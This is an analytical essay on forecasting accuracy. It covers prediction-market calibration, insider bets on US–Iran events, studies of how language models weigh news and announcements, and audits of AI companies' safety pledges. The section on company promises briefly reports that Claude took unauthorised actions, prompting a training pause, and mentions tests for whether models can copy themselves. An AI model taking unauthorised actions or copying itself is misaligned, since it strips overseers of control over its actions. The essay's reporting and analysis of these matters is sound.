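On political questions, prediction markets err more like the crowd than like officials. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. By Le's estimate, when a political contract trades at 70 cents a week before it closes, the event happens about 83% of the time. At 30 cents, it happens about 17% of the time.

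Very cheap contracts show a similar pattern, which gamblers call the favourite–longshot bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding each purchase until the market settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. If the loss applied evenly across prices below 10 cents, a 5-cent contract would pay out about 4% of the time.

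The loss shrinks to 6.3 cents if every contract has equal weight, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if the researchers first group related contracts by event. In politics, cheap contracts lost money on both main calculations. Unlikely political events therefore seem slightly overpriced, though usually by only a point or two at these prices.

This fits the idea that traders pay too much attention to dramatic announcements, but the evidence is weak because neither study separates events that someone had announced from other events. Le's political category, for instance, mixes elections with government policy.

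About 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets settle as "No". Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that the creator of a program that always bets "No" keeps losing money. Betting "No" makes money only if the price of "Yes" is too high, and traders already know that most dramatic events don't happen.

### Whether and when

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measures how often Polymarket prices gave warning of events that happened. It dates 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts by the first web report of each. One day before that report, the price was on the right side of 50% for 56% of the events. For 51 central bank interest rate decisions, it was on the right side every time.

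Traders had two advantages in forecasting the rate decisions. They knew the dates, and central bankers usually hint at their decisions because they don't want to surprise markets. Governments planning an attack often want to surprise people. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the hints and how much from the calendar. The 56% also doesn't prove that prices were too low, because the sample contains only events that happened. If traders correctly give ten possible strikes a 30% chance each, about three will happen, and all three will count as misses by this measure.

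Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, which lets researchers separate whether traders expected an event from when they expected it. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while contracts for 31 March and 31 December cost 63 and 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but they saw only a 27% chance (0.20 divided by 0.75) that, if it happened, it would happen within the week. Across 282 such sets of contracts, Fan and colleagues found that only about one-eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

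When a contract's price is high after a threat, a forecaster should check the contract's deadline before using the price for a question with an earlier deadline. In April 2026 Trump announced that he was "permanently opening" the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran had closed during the war. According to JBizNews' *Trump Says He’s ‘Permanently Opening’ Hormuz, But Do Prediction Markets Agree?*, the odds of a US–Iran peace deal then rose by 28 to 43 points for every major deadline. Traders gave a permanent deal by 22 April a 41% chance, but that date passed without one. A few days later, the contract for 30 April cost 6 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Trump say "Ceasefire" this week?* (2026), a page of market prices. The two governments announced an agreement in June.

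Traders can also distinguish an announcement from the act it promises. In August, Trump promised an answer on a Hormuz agreement within 48 hours. Benzinga's *Trump Says Hormuz Deal Could Come Within 48 Hours* (2026) reported that Polymarket's traders saw a wide gap between an announcement and ships actually moving.

### What insiders' trades reveal

Someone who knows of a secret plan can bet on it while the government says something else. Such trades are revealed behaviour, but they reveal what the trader believes, before the government itself has acted. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched for such trades in every market that had settled by mid-March 2026, counting cases where one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less.

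If the prices were right, no more than 35% of these bets should have won. Overall, 14% did. The rate was 24% in election markets, where millions of voters decide the outcome, and 52% in markets on military action, where a few officials decide.

The Collective examined the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites on Saturday 21 June 2025. Two days earlier, the White House had said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. In the markets on whether a strike would come by Saturday, Sunday or Monday, traders placed 19 such bets, most in the hours before the bombing. Eight accounts made $1.8 million between them. The operation used decoy bombers and needed no visible build-up in the region just beforehand, so outsiders had little chance of working out the date.

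But outsiders could see that a strike was likely. Asterisk (2026) reports that markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. The White House statement was also compatible with an attack two days later, so a forecaster who read "within two weeks" as a deadline rather than a delay would have made a smaller mistake.

The 52% is weaker evidence of insider trading than it looks, partly because one event can settle many contracts. The strike on Iran in February 2026 settled 18 open contracts as "Yes", so a few surprising attacks could produce hundreds of winning bets even if all the buyers were guessing. Counting by event might change the result a great deal, as it did for cheap contracts in general. The Collective also measured time back from when Polymarket settled each market, which happens after the event, so some late buyers may have been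 reacting to the first reports. It accepts that unlikely bets can also win through luck or because the prices were wrong.

Bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran show how hard the signals are to read. Sweet and Keller (2026) of the Associated Press reported that on 7 April 2026, new accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on a ceasefire that day. Trump's language had become much more threatening in the hours before he announced the ceasefire. NDTV's *Insider Leak?* counted at least 50 new accounts that bet on "Yes" before his announcement. If some of those buyers knew about the deal, their trades were a better guide than his words to what he would do.

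Two weeks earlier, eight new accounts had bet almost $70,000 on a ceasefire before 31 March and stood to win nearly $820,000. This also appeared to be insider trading, according to The Times of Israel's *Polymarket bets on US-Iran ceasefire appear to suggest insider trading*, but the ceasefire came a week too late. The accounts seem to have opened at about the time Trump posted that he was considering "winding down" the strikes. The buyers may just have believed his public statement, or they may have known about a real plan that was delayed, and outsiders can't tell which.

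Following such accounts doesn't seem to help forecasters much. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts profited from betting on when events would happen, but no group's trades improved on the current price in predicting whether an event would happen within days. Most of what insiders know either reaches the price quickly or never reaches it. Forecasters can therefore use the price and ignore the accounts. If the price of a contract on military action jumps while officials issue denials, the jump deserves more weight than the denials.

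### No direct test exists

No published study appears to directly measure how much weight human forecasters give to official statements, or how much they should give. Such a study would need forecasting questions labelled by whether an official had said something relevant, or a large set of price movements after announcements, including announcements that officials later reversed.

Several sources come close to measuring how much weight forecasters should give to powerful actors' statements. Asterisk's article identifies 184 markets, with $173 million in trading, on whether claims by governments and chief executives were credible. But two-thirds of that money was traded on questions about the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and most of the rest on questions about Trump. The article gives no separate accuracy score for the 184 markets. Fan and colleagues have the outcomes and the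 dates, but they left out events that depended on statements. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) measures how Kalshi prices respond to news and finds that they can adjust gradually. However, its news comes from basketball games, which is easier to interpret than a threat because each basket is worth a known number of points.

Single cases can't show how much a powerful actor's statement moves the odds, because other news usually arrives at the same time. When Trump announced that he was opening the Strait of Hormuz, the news site Axios had just reported that the two governments were negotiating a written agreement. The odds of a deal jumped, but nobody can tell how much of the jump his announcement caused.

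### A test that would work

Researchers could start by listing possible acts, such as a new tariff by each large economy on each of its main trading partners in each quarter. They shouldn't start from existing forecasting questions. People often write those after someone has made a threat, so the set would contain few unannounced acts to compare with the threatened ones.

For each act, researchers would record whether an official had made a statement about it before the forecast date, and whether that statement was a promise, a conditional threat, a plan, a denial or a prediction. They would then match each act that an official had mentioned with an unmentioned one that had the same kind of actor, the same time limit and a similar base rate. Language models could do much of the sorting. Fan and colleagues used one to date their events, with two independent searches for each event and a third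 when the first two disagreed. The coders, human or machine, should see only documents from before the forecast date, so that knowing the outcome doesn't affect how they classify the statement.

Suppose 30% of threatened tariffs take effect, compared with 10% of matched tariffs that nobody threatened. The odds are 3 to 7 for the first group and 1 to 9 for the second, so they are about 3.9 times as high for threatened tariffs. Suppose also that forecasters gave the first group an average probability of 45% and the second 8%. Their odds were about 9.4 times as high for threatened tariffs, so they gave threats too much weight. Repeating this comparison for each kind of statement would show which kinds forecasters overrate.

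Matching can't remove every difference, because governments choose what to threaten. A second experiment could use Friedman's method of randomly assigning people different versions of a question. All the forecasters would get the same background, but only half would see the official statement. The topics would have to be obscure, such as a provincial government's budget, so that the other half hadn't already heard the statement.

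If the events happen 25% of the time, and people who haven't seen the statement say 15%, their expected Brier score is 0.1975. If the statement moves people to 30%, the score improves to 0.19. If it moves them to 50%, the score worsens to 0.25, and they would have forecast better without reading it. The first experiment measures how useful a statement is as evidence, and the second measures how people respond to it.

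Market prices allow a third test. Researchers would take every official announcement of a given kind, leave out those that came with other important news, and record the price of the relevant contract an hour before and an hour after. If prices rise from 20 to 40 cents on average, about 40% of the events should happen. If only 25% do, traders raised the price by 20 points when a 5-point rise was justified. The sample has to include announcements that officials carried out, because a study of only reversed announcements would find that traders had overreacted even if their prices were reasonable.

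Testing this would take many questions. Researchers would need about 60 acts in each group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 30%, and nearly 700 to detect one between 10% and 15%, which is probably closer to how much many statements should shift a forecast. Contracts that depend on the same event would count only once. The 303 questions Martin analysed would be too few to measure a weak signal for even one kind of statement.

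## How language models weigh announcements and news

Researchers can test how news changes a language model's forecast by asking it the same question twice, once with a news article in its prompt and once without. A similar experiment on people needs two groups, because people can't forget a speech they have heard. Studies have done this with models since 2025, but none has yet isolated the effect of an official's own words.

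### How the systems work and how accurate they are

A forecasting system combines a language model with search tools and ordinary software. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical design. The model writes several search queries for a question, and the search tool returns articles published before the forecast date. The model rates each article's relevance, drops the least relevant and summarises the rest. It then reasons through the question several times, and the software takes the median of its answers. For Trump's threatened tariff on Canadian cars, the search would easily find his announcement. It would reveal the lack of an executive order only if a journalist had reported that there was none.

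News matters because models have little information about most questions without it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, giving them only the questions. On markets that closed after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the average rate of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The gain was small even though some of these markets closed before some of the models' training data ended.

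The main public comparison of language models with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Software writes half of its question types from templates and data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The rest come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

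Language models caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

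Metaculus runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and bots. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Robert de Neufville, who had doubted a year earlier that models could compete with the best people, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close. Bots then held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. (He works with a company that builds such bots.)

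Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares today's systems with forecasts people made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this problem, since people and bots forecast in the same season, and its result is nearly the same.

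Neither result is much evidence of how well models judge announcements. On the data questions, where models overtook people first, officials' statements seldom matter. On the market questions, a system can do well by copying the market price, which already reflects what traders think of any announcement. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a writer called Dominus checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None clearly beat the prices they were given on market questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

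A language model can improve an existing forecast even when its own is less accurate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined the forecasts of four models with those of markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but the combination reduced their error by 3.35%. The improvement was only about half as large when the models saw the existing forecast first. A model's forecast about an announcement should therefore add more if it is made before the model sees the market price.

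### When news makes a forecast worse

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested whether more information improves language models' forecasts, using 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. Four models answered each question from its text and date alone, then again with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened.

The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models, and the Brier scores of GPT-5, the newest of them.

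| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news | GPT-5 Brier without news | GPT-5 Brier with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Across all six subjects, accuracy went from 64% without the news to 62% with it, so overall the news didn't help these models. But GPT-5's Brier score improved in every subject except entertainment, which suggests that better models benefit more from the same articles. With 25 questions in each subject, most of the differences could be due to chance.

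The Brier scores of the other models may be unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news and still scored 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", and the scoring treated the confidence as the probability of "yes". A model that answered "no" with 85% confidence would have been scored as if it had given the event an 85% chance.

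Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one. In their example of recency bias, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it gave a probability of 0.34 and answered "no". After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that analysts were raising their targets, it raised the probability to 0.54 and answered "yes". The index was not above 6,050 that day, so the model's Brier score worsened from 0.12 to 0.29.

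The example of "rumour overweighting" is close to a forecast about a threat. The question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model started from the base rate, as forecasters are told to do, and predicted "no" with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the friction of policymaking. With news, it predicted "yes" with a confidence of 0.65, because headlines had described a rise to 150% as "likely". The tariff never reached that level.

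In the last example, the model changed its definition of a term. Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, it at first correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month. But the search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched its answer to "no" because registration for trade shows opens earlier. A model could similarly change its reading of words such as "pause" in political announcements.

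These are single cases chosen to illustrate the mistakes, and Karkar and Chopra don't report how common each one was. They also had to remove articles that the search tool had wrongly dated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain why it is hard to keep later knowledge out of such searches completely. When they limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began, because the search engine used later knowledge to rank old pages. A search for old threats may similarly favour the ones that governments carried out, because people went on writing about them. A test on past events would then make threats look more reliable than they were.

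### Too little movement and too much

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured how far models changed their forecasts in response to news, using the Metaculus crowd as the standard. They collected 1,613 question-news pairs in which the news seemed to have prompted discussion among the forecasters. They asked each model for a forecast with the question alone and then with the news added, and compared its change with the crowd's over the same period.

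The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but by far too little, and sometimes moved the wrong way. In one illustration, good news raises the crowd's forecast from 60% to 65% but lowers the model's from 60% to 55%. Models trained to reason at length did better than the basic versions. But all the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than those in the systems that match superforecasters.

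Part of the gap probably comes from the test's design. The crowd could draw on everything published between the two dates, while the model saw one headline, so the model should have moved less. The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of five percentage points. Finally, the test uses the crowd's forecast as a stand-in for the right answer, so if forecasters overreact to an announcement, it penalizes a model that doesn't.

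Lu and Zhang found the opposite problem, also in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 ForecastBench questions, the average forecast was 0.20 when the search found no article and 0.46 when it found three to five. Only 15% of the events happened. Events with more coverage may have been somewhat more likely than the rest, but probably not three times as likely. The models seem to have treated the existence of articles about an event as evidence that it would happen.

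The same article moved the forecast by the same amount whether it was labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. A human reader would usually trust the agency more, and would also notice when several outlets were repeating one agency's story.

A president's public threat produces many articles within hours, all based on the same statement. Suppose an event has a 15% chance and the threat has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should double the odds and raise the forecast to 26%. A forecaster who treats five articles as five independent pieces of evidence will double the odds five times and arrive at 85%. Filtering the articles for relevance doesn't help, since all five are relevant, and filtering for recency favours the latest statement over the older record of what the speaker has done.

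One response, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is to have the system keep a written summary of its current view and revise it after each new piece of evidence. In the paper's comparison on ForecastBench questions, this was the only method using a language model that significantly beat a simple baseline made from crowd forecasts and past frequencies. The gain was larger on the data questions than overall, so the result isn't yet evidence that the method handles announcements better.

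### News from the war in Ukraine

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how news affects forecasts in one conflict. It used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a particular place by a particular date, and 46 were about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. The models made about 93,000 predictions of the market price six hours to seven days ahead.

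The researchers varied only what the models could read. The simplest version gave a model a description of the market and its current price. Other versions added a price chart, English-language news, or all the English material together, including a war map and traders' comments. The last version added Ukrainian military sources, such as General Staff reports and posts by military bloggers.

On the territorial questions, forecasts made from the barest version overestimated the chance of Russian capture by an average of 2 points, measured against the market price. Forecasts made with all the English material overestimated it by 3.4 points. When the English material raised a forecast of capture, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. Forecasts made from the price chart alone had smaller errors than those made from the full set of English sources. The Ukrainian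 sources reduced the tilt towards Russia in all three main models, but their effect on accuracy was mixed.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. In it, Russia "advances into" territory 77 times and Ukraine never does. The models considered what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, but never what would follow if Ukraine did. English-language reports accurately described a long series of Russian attacks, but an attack toward a town is weak evidence that the town will fall by the end of the month.

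The 64% to 72% error rate probably overstates the harm. Only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in "yes", so most prices had to fall towards zero. A forecaster who raised forecasts at random would also have been wrong more than half the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare the error rate with 50%, but a better baseline would be how often prices fell. They also ran a model whose training data included the outcomes, and its upward moves were wrong 72% of the time. They take this as proof that the fault is in the articles, but falling prices could produce the same result.

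Polymarket traders made a similar mistake, overestimating Russian territorial capture by 3.5 points. Since the models' forecasts were even higher than the market's prices, they were probably further from reality than their scores suggest. The traders' overestimate also fits the last section's finding that low-priced political contracts tend to be slightly overpriced.

The news didn't harm predictions on the diplomatic markets, and it slightly improved one model's. This may be because much diplomatic news consists of officials saying what they will or won't accept, and those officials often make the decision, whereas reports from the front describe attacks whose outcome nobody controls. But the study didn't separate statements from other news, and diplomatic questions may also be easier for other reasons. Adding the Ukrainian military sources made the diplomatic predictions worse, which suggests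 that irrelevant text is itself harmful.

All three models also confidently but wrongly predicted that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit to a papal funeral. Etiquette suggests a suit, but he had dressed in military style in public since 2022, and his own habit was the better base rate.

### A written rule for rhetoric and hard data

A developer can also tell a model how much weight to give to what people say. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, does this while testing whether news improves forecasts of markets, weather, electricity demand and political events. For the event questions, which come from Polymarket, its prompt gives the model a different order of priority for each subject.

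| Subject | Evidence to put first | Evidence to put lower |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and economics | Market prices and hard data | Rhetorical signals |
| Politics and conflict | Structural constraints, such as vote counts and logistics, and signals of intent | Market prices, which can be slow |
| Technology and AI | Benchmarks, computing capacity and the view of developers | Company announcements and executives' hype |

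Much of this is sensible, since a company launching a product gains from exaggeration however good the product is, and nobody can fake a vote count for long. But the rule sorts statements by subject, rather than by what the speaker would gain from being believed, as the theory of cheap talk does. A company that admits a delay is speaking against its interest and deserves more weight than its launch publicity, yet the rule treats both as company announcements. In politics, the rule gives signals of intent the same weight as logistics. A model that followed it before Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have had to weigh the official denials as heavily as the blood supplies Russia had moved near the border.

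The rule for finance gives too little weight to central bank guidance, as the benchmark's own example shows. The question, asked as of 12 October 2025, was what the US Federal Reserve would decide that December. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro called the Fed's published projections the most critical evidence. They implied another half a percentage point of cuts over the year's two remaining meetings, and market prices implied almost the same. The model gave an 88% chance to a quarter-point cut, which is what the Fed did. It reached the right answer by giving the official statement more weight than the price, contrary to its instructions.

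Tan and colleagues report that news improved event forecasts by about 25%, and that it helped more as the deadline approached. With news, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.458 to 0.417 when a question opened, and from 0.440 to 0.288 when a tenth of the time remained (lower is better). These scores are limited evidence of how well models weigh news, because the researchers asked each model only for the probability of the outcome that occurred. A model that answered 90% to every question would have scored 0.01. If reading articles makes a model more inclined to believe whatever the question describes, as it did in Lu and Zhang's tests, the scores would improve for that reason too.

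The other limit is that the comparison tests the news but not the rule. Testing the rule would require running the same questions with it, without it and with its priorities reversed, and asking about outcomes that didn't occur as well as those that did. If the scores hardly changed, the model would be either ignoring the rule or already weighing evidence that way.

### Testing one statement at a time

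None of these studies isolates the effect of an official's own statement, so they can't show whether models give such statements too much weight. Karkar and Chopra added ten snippets at once, and Khandoga and colleagues added whole collections of articles. Yuan and colleagues came closest by adding a single news item, but that item could be about a poll, a court ruling or a battle instead of a minister's promise.

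A paired-prompt test could measure with little effort how a language model weighs announcements and news. Researchers would choose decisions that governments or companies made after the model's training data ended, and collect background documents from before any official spoke about those decisions. The model would then forecast each decision several times from the same background, with different text added each time.

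| Text added to the background | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives the starting forecast |
| A neutral article on the same subject | Measures the effect of extra text alone |
| The official's statement | Measures the effect of the statement, after subtracting that of the neutral article |
| Five articles reporting the same statement | Checks whether the model counts one statement several times |
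| The same words from someone with no power to act | Checks whether the model considers who is speaking |

The neutral article is necessary because Lu and Zhang's models raised their forecasts when given more text. Without it, an experimenter could mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of what ministers say.

The change in the odds gives the likelihood ratio that the model is implicitly using. Suppose the model gives a threatened tariff a 10% chance after the neutral article and a 40% chance after the threat. The odds have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the implicit likelihood ratio is 6. If 25% of such threatened tariffs take effect, the odds should be 1:3, and the right ratio from the same starting point is 3.

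In this example the model was right to raise its forecast, but it raised it too far. It was 15 points too low before it read the threat and 15 points too high afterwards, so its expected Brier score is 0.21 in both cases. Researchers would count this as a success if they checked only whether the model moved in the right direction, and would conclude that the threat contained no information if they checked only the scores.

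Researchers would have to check that the background doesn't reveal the statement. They would need to leave out later articles, which often mention it in passing, and market prices, which already reflect it. The question itself can also be a clue, since a capable model may infer from it that somebody has made a threat. Generating questions from a list of possible acts, as in the test for human forecasters in the last section, would reduce this risk. Models also give different answers on different runs, so each version needs many repeats.

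Conditional threats need a further pair of prompts, one in which the target gives way and one in which it refuses, because a threat should affect the forecast differently in each case. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the challenges that remain now that AI equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions. Researchers can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. If Canada makes a deal in December, they cannot check the model's forecast for a refusal. To judge its forecasts for refusals, they would need a large set of threats, including some where the target refused.

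## What AI companies promise and what they do

AI companies have made many public safety commitments since 2023, and their chief executives set dates for products and research goals. Researchers have scored one set of these commitments in detail. Forecasters have to track the rest case by case.

### The White House audit

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

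Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came top with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was about 53%. On securing model weights it was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The published paper also gives 22.9% for weights, which can't be right. Each of the five companies above zero met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 21%.)

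These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company earned a point if the researchers found public documents from the company showing that it had taken the action being scored. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them. It may have good reason not to publish how it protects its model weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. Some of the signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

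The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

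Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, shows how a company can technically keep a promise without achieving much. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report problems. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such schemes but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

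The 53% isn't comparable to the 59% of election pledges that governing parties keep, because the pledge researchers looked for laws and budgets and the audit looked for documents. The audit also has no comparison group of similar companies that never signed, so forecasters can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it. All 16 companies publish what their models can do, for instance, but that is advertising they would surely do anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing mostly showed which companies were already doing these things.

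### Promises with dates

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never come close to the 20%. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure.

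Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the team would have received less than it sounded, because the promise covered only a fifth of the computing power "secured to date" in 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or 5 a year over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% in the first year to about 1% in the fourth. The wording alone should have led forecasters to give a low probability that OpenAI would spend a fifth of its computing power on this research.

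In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new model monitoring at about 20%. The number matches the 2023 pledge, but the two are unrelated. OpenAI adopted the monitoring after a security incident, and the compute is used to watch models, not to do the research that the team was meant to do.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About ten of the 16 met it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs when they signed, so their promise gave no new information about what they would do. Of the other 13, about seven published theirs by the deadline, most of them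 in the last few weeks before it, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI published only a draft, said it would revise it within three months, and took about six.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published a safety framework than whether it follows it. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March but published safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It had called the March version experimental, so the dispute depended partly on what counts as a release.

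OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, shows how a product date slips. On 31 March 2025 Altman said the model would come "in the coming months". In June he said to expect it later in the summer, but not that month. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

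Altman's original promise came true, but the more exact dates that followed did not. Each delay notice reliably ruled out the old date but was a poor guide to the new one. A company gains little by announcing a false delay, but it has strong reason to sound hopeful about the new date. The same applies to the January date for Anthropic's next pretraining run.

In the fourth case, the company withdrew its promise. In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors carried on.

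Anthropic still paused some training six months after withdrawing its promise, after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if its own guardrails were followed. In November it disclosed the pretraining delay. Withdrawing the promise therefore changed what critics could hold Anthropic to, but it is weaker evidence about what the company will do. The withdrawal probably matters most for long pauses, when a company loses more to its rivals, and neither of these pauses tested that.

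A commenter on StanislavKrym's post tried to work out when Anthropic would stop altogether. Suppose its leaders think that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20% chance of disaster is alarming. So Anthropic would stop only when its estimate for itself fell below its estimate for its rivals. The figures are the commenter's, but they show how Amodei could sincerely promise to stop if he concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, and still carry on at a level of risk that most people would think justified stopping.

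The last case is a research goal that Altman announced in October 2025. He said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might totally fail. OpenAI gave no public test for what counts as an intern, so there is no clear way to judge whether it met the September date. On a loose reading it did. By November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of problems in mathematics. Anyone writing a question about the 2028 goal would do well to choose a measurable stand-in now, such as a set of research tasks that the system must complete without help.

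In these five cases, OpenAI did best on its capability goal, less well on its product dates, and worst on giving resources to safety. One would expect this order from a company in a race, but five cases can't establish it. These are also cases that people remember, and people remember broken promises better than kept ones.

### What a wrong statement costs

A company loses much more by being wrong in a document it files with a regulator than by being wrong about the same thing in an interview. That difference is a rough guide to the likelihood ratio a forecaster should give each statement.

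| Channel, from cheapest to most costly | What the company risks if the statement is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or spokesperson's reply | Some embarrassment | Both companies' replies to Axios in November 2026 |
| Blog post or essay | A written record that staff and critics can quote | Amodei's account of the pretraining delay |
| Published policy | Criticism for breaking it or for visibly rewriting it | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
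| Contract | A lawsuit or lost money | Agreements with outside evaluators |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors and action by the regulator | Anthropic's documents for its share offering |

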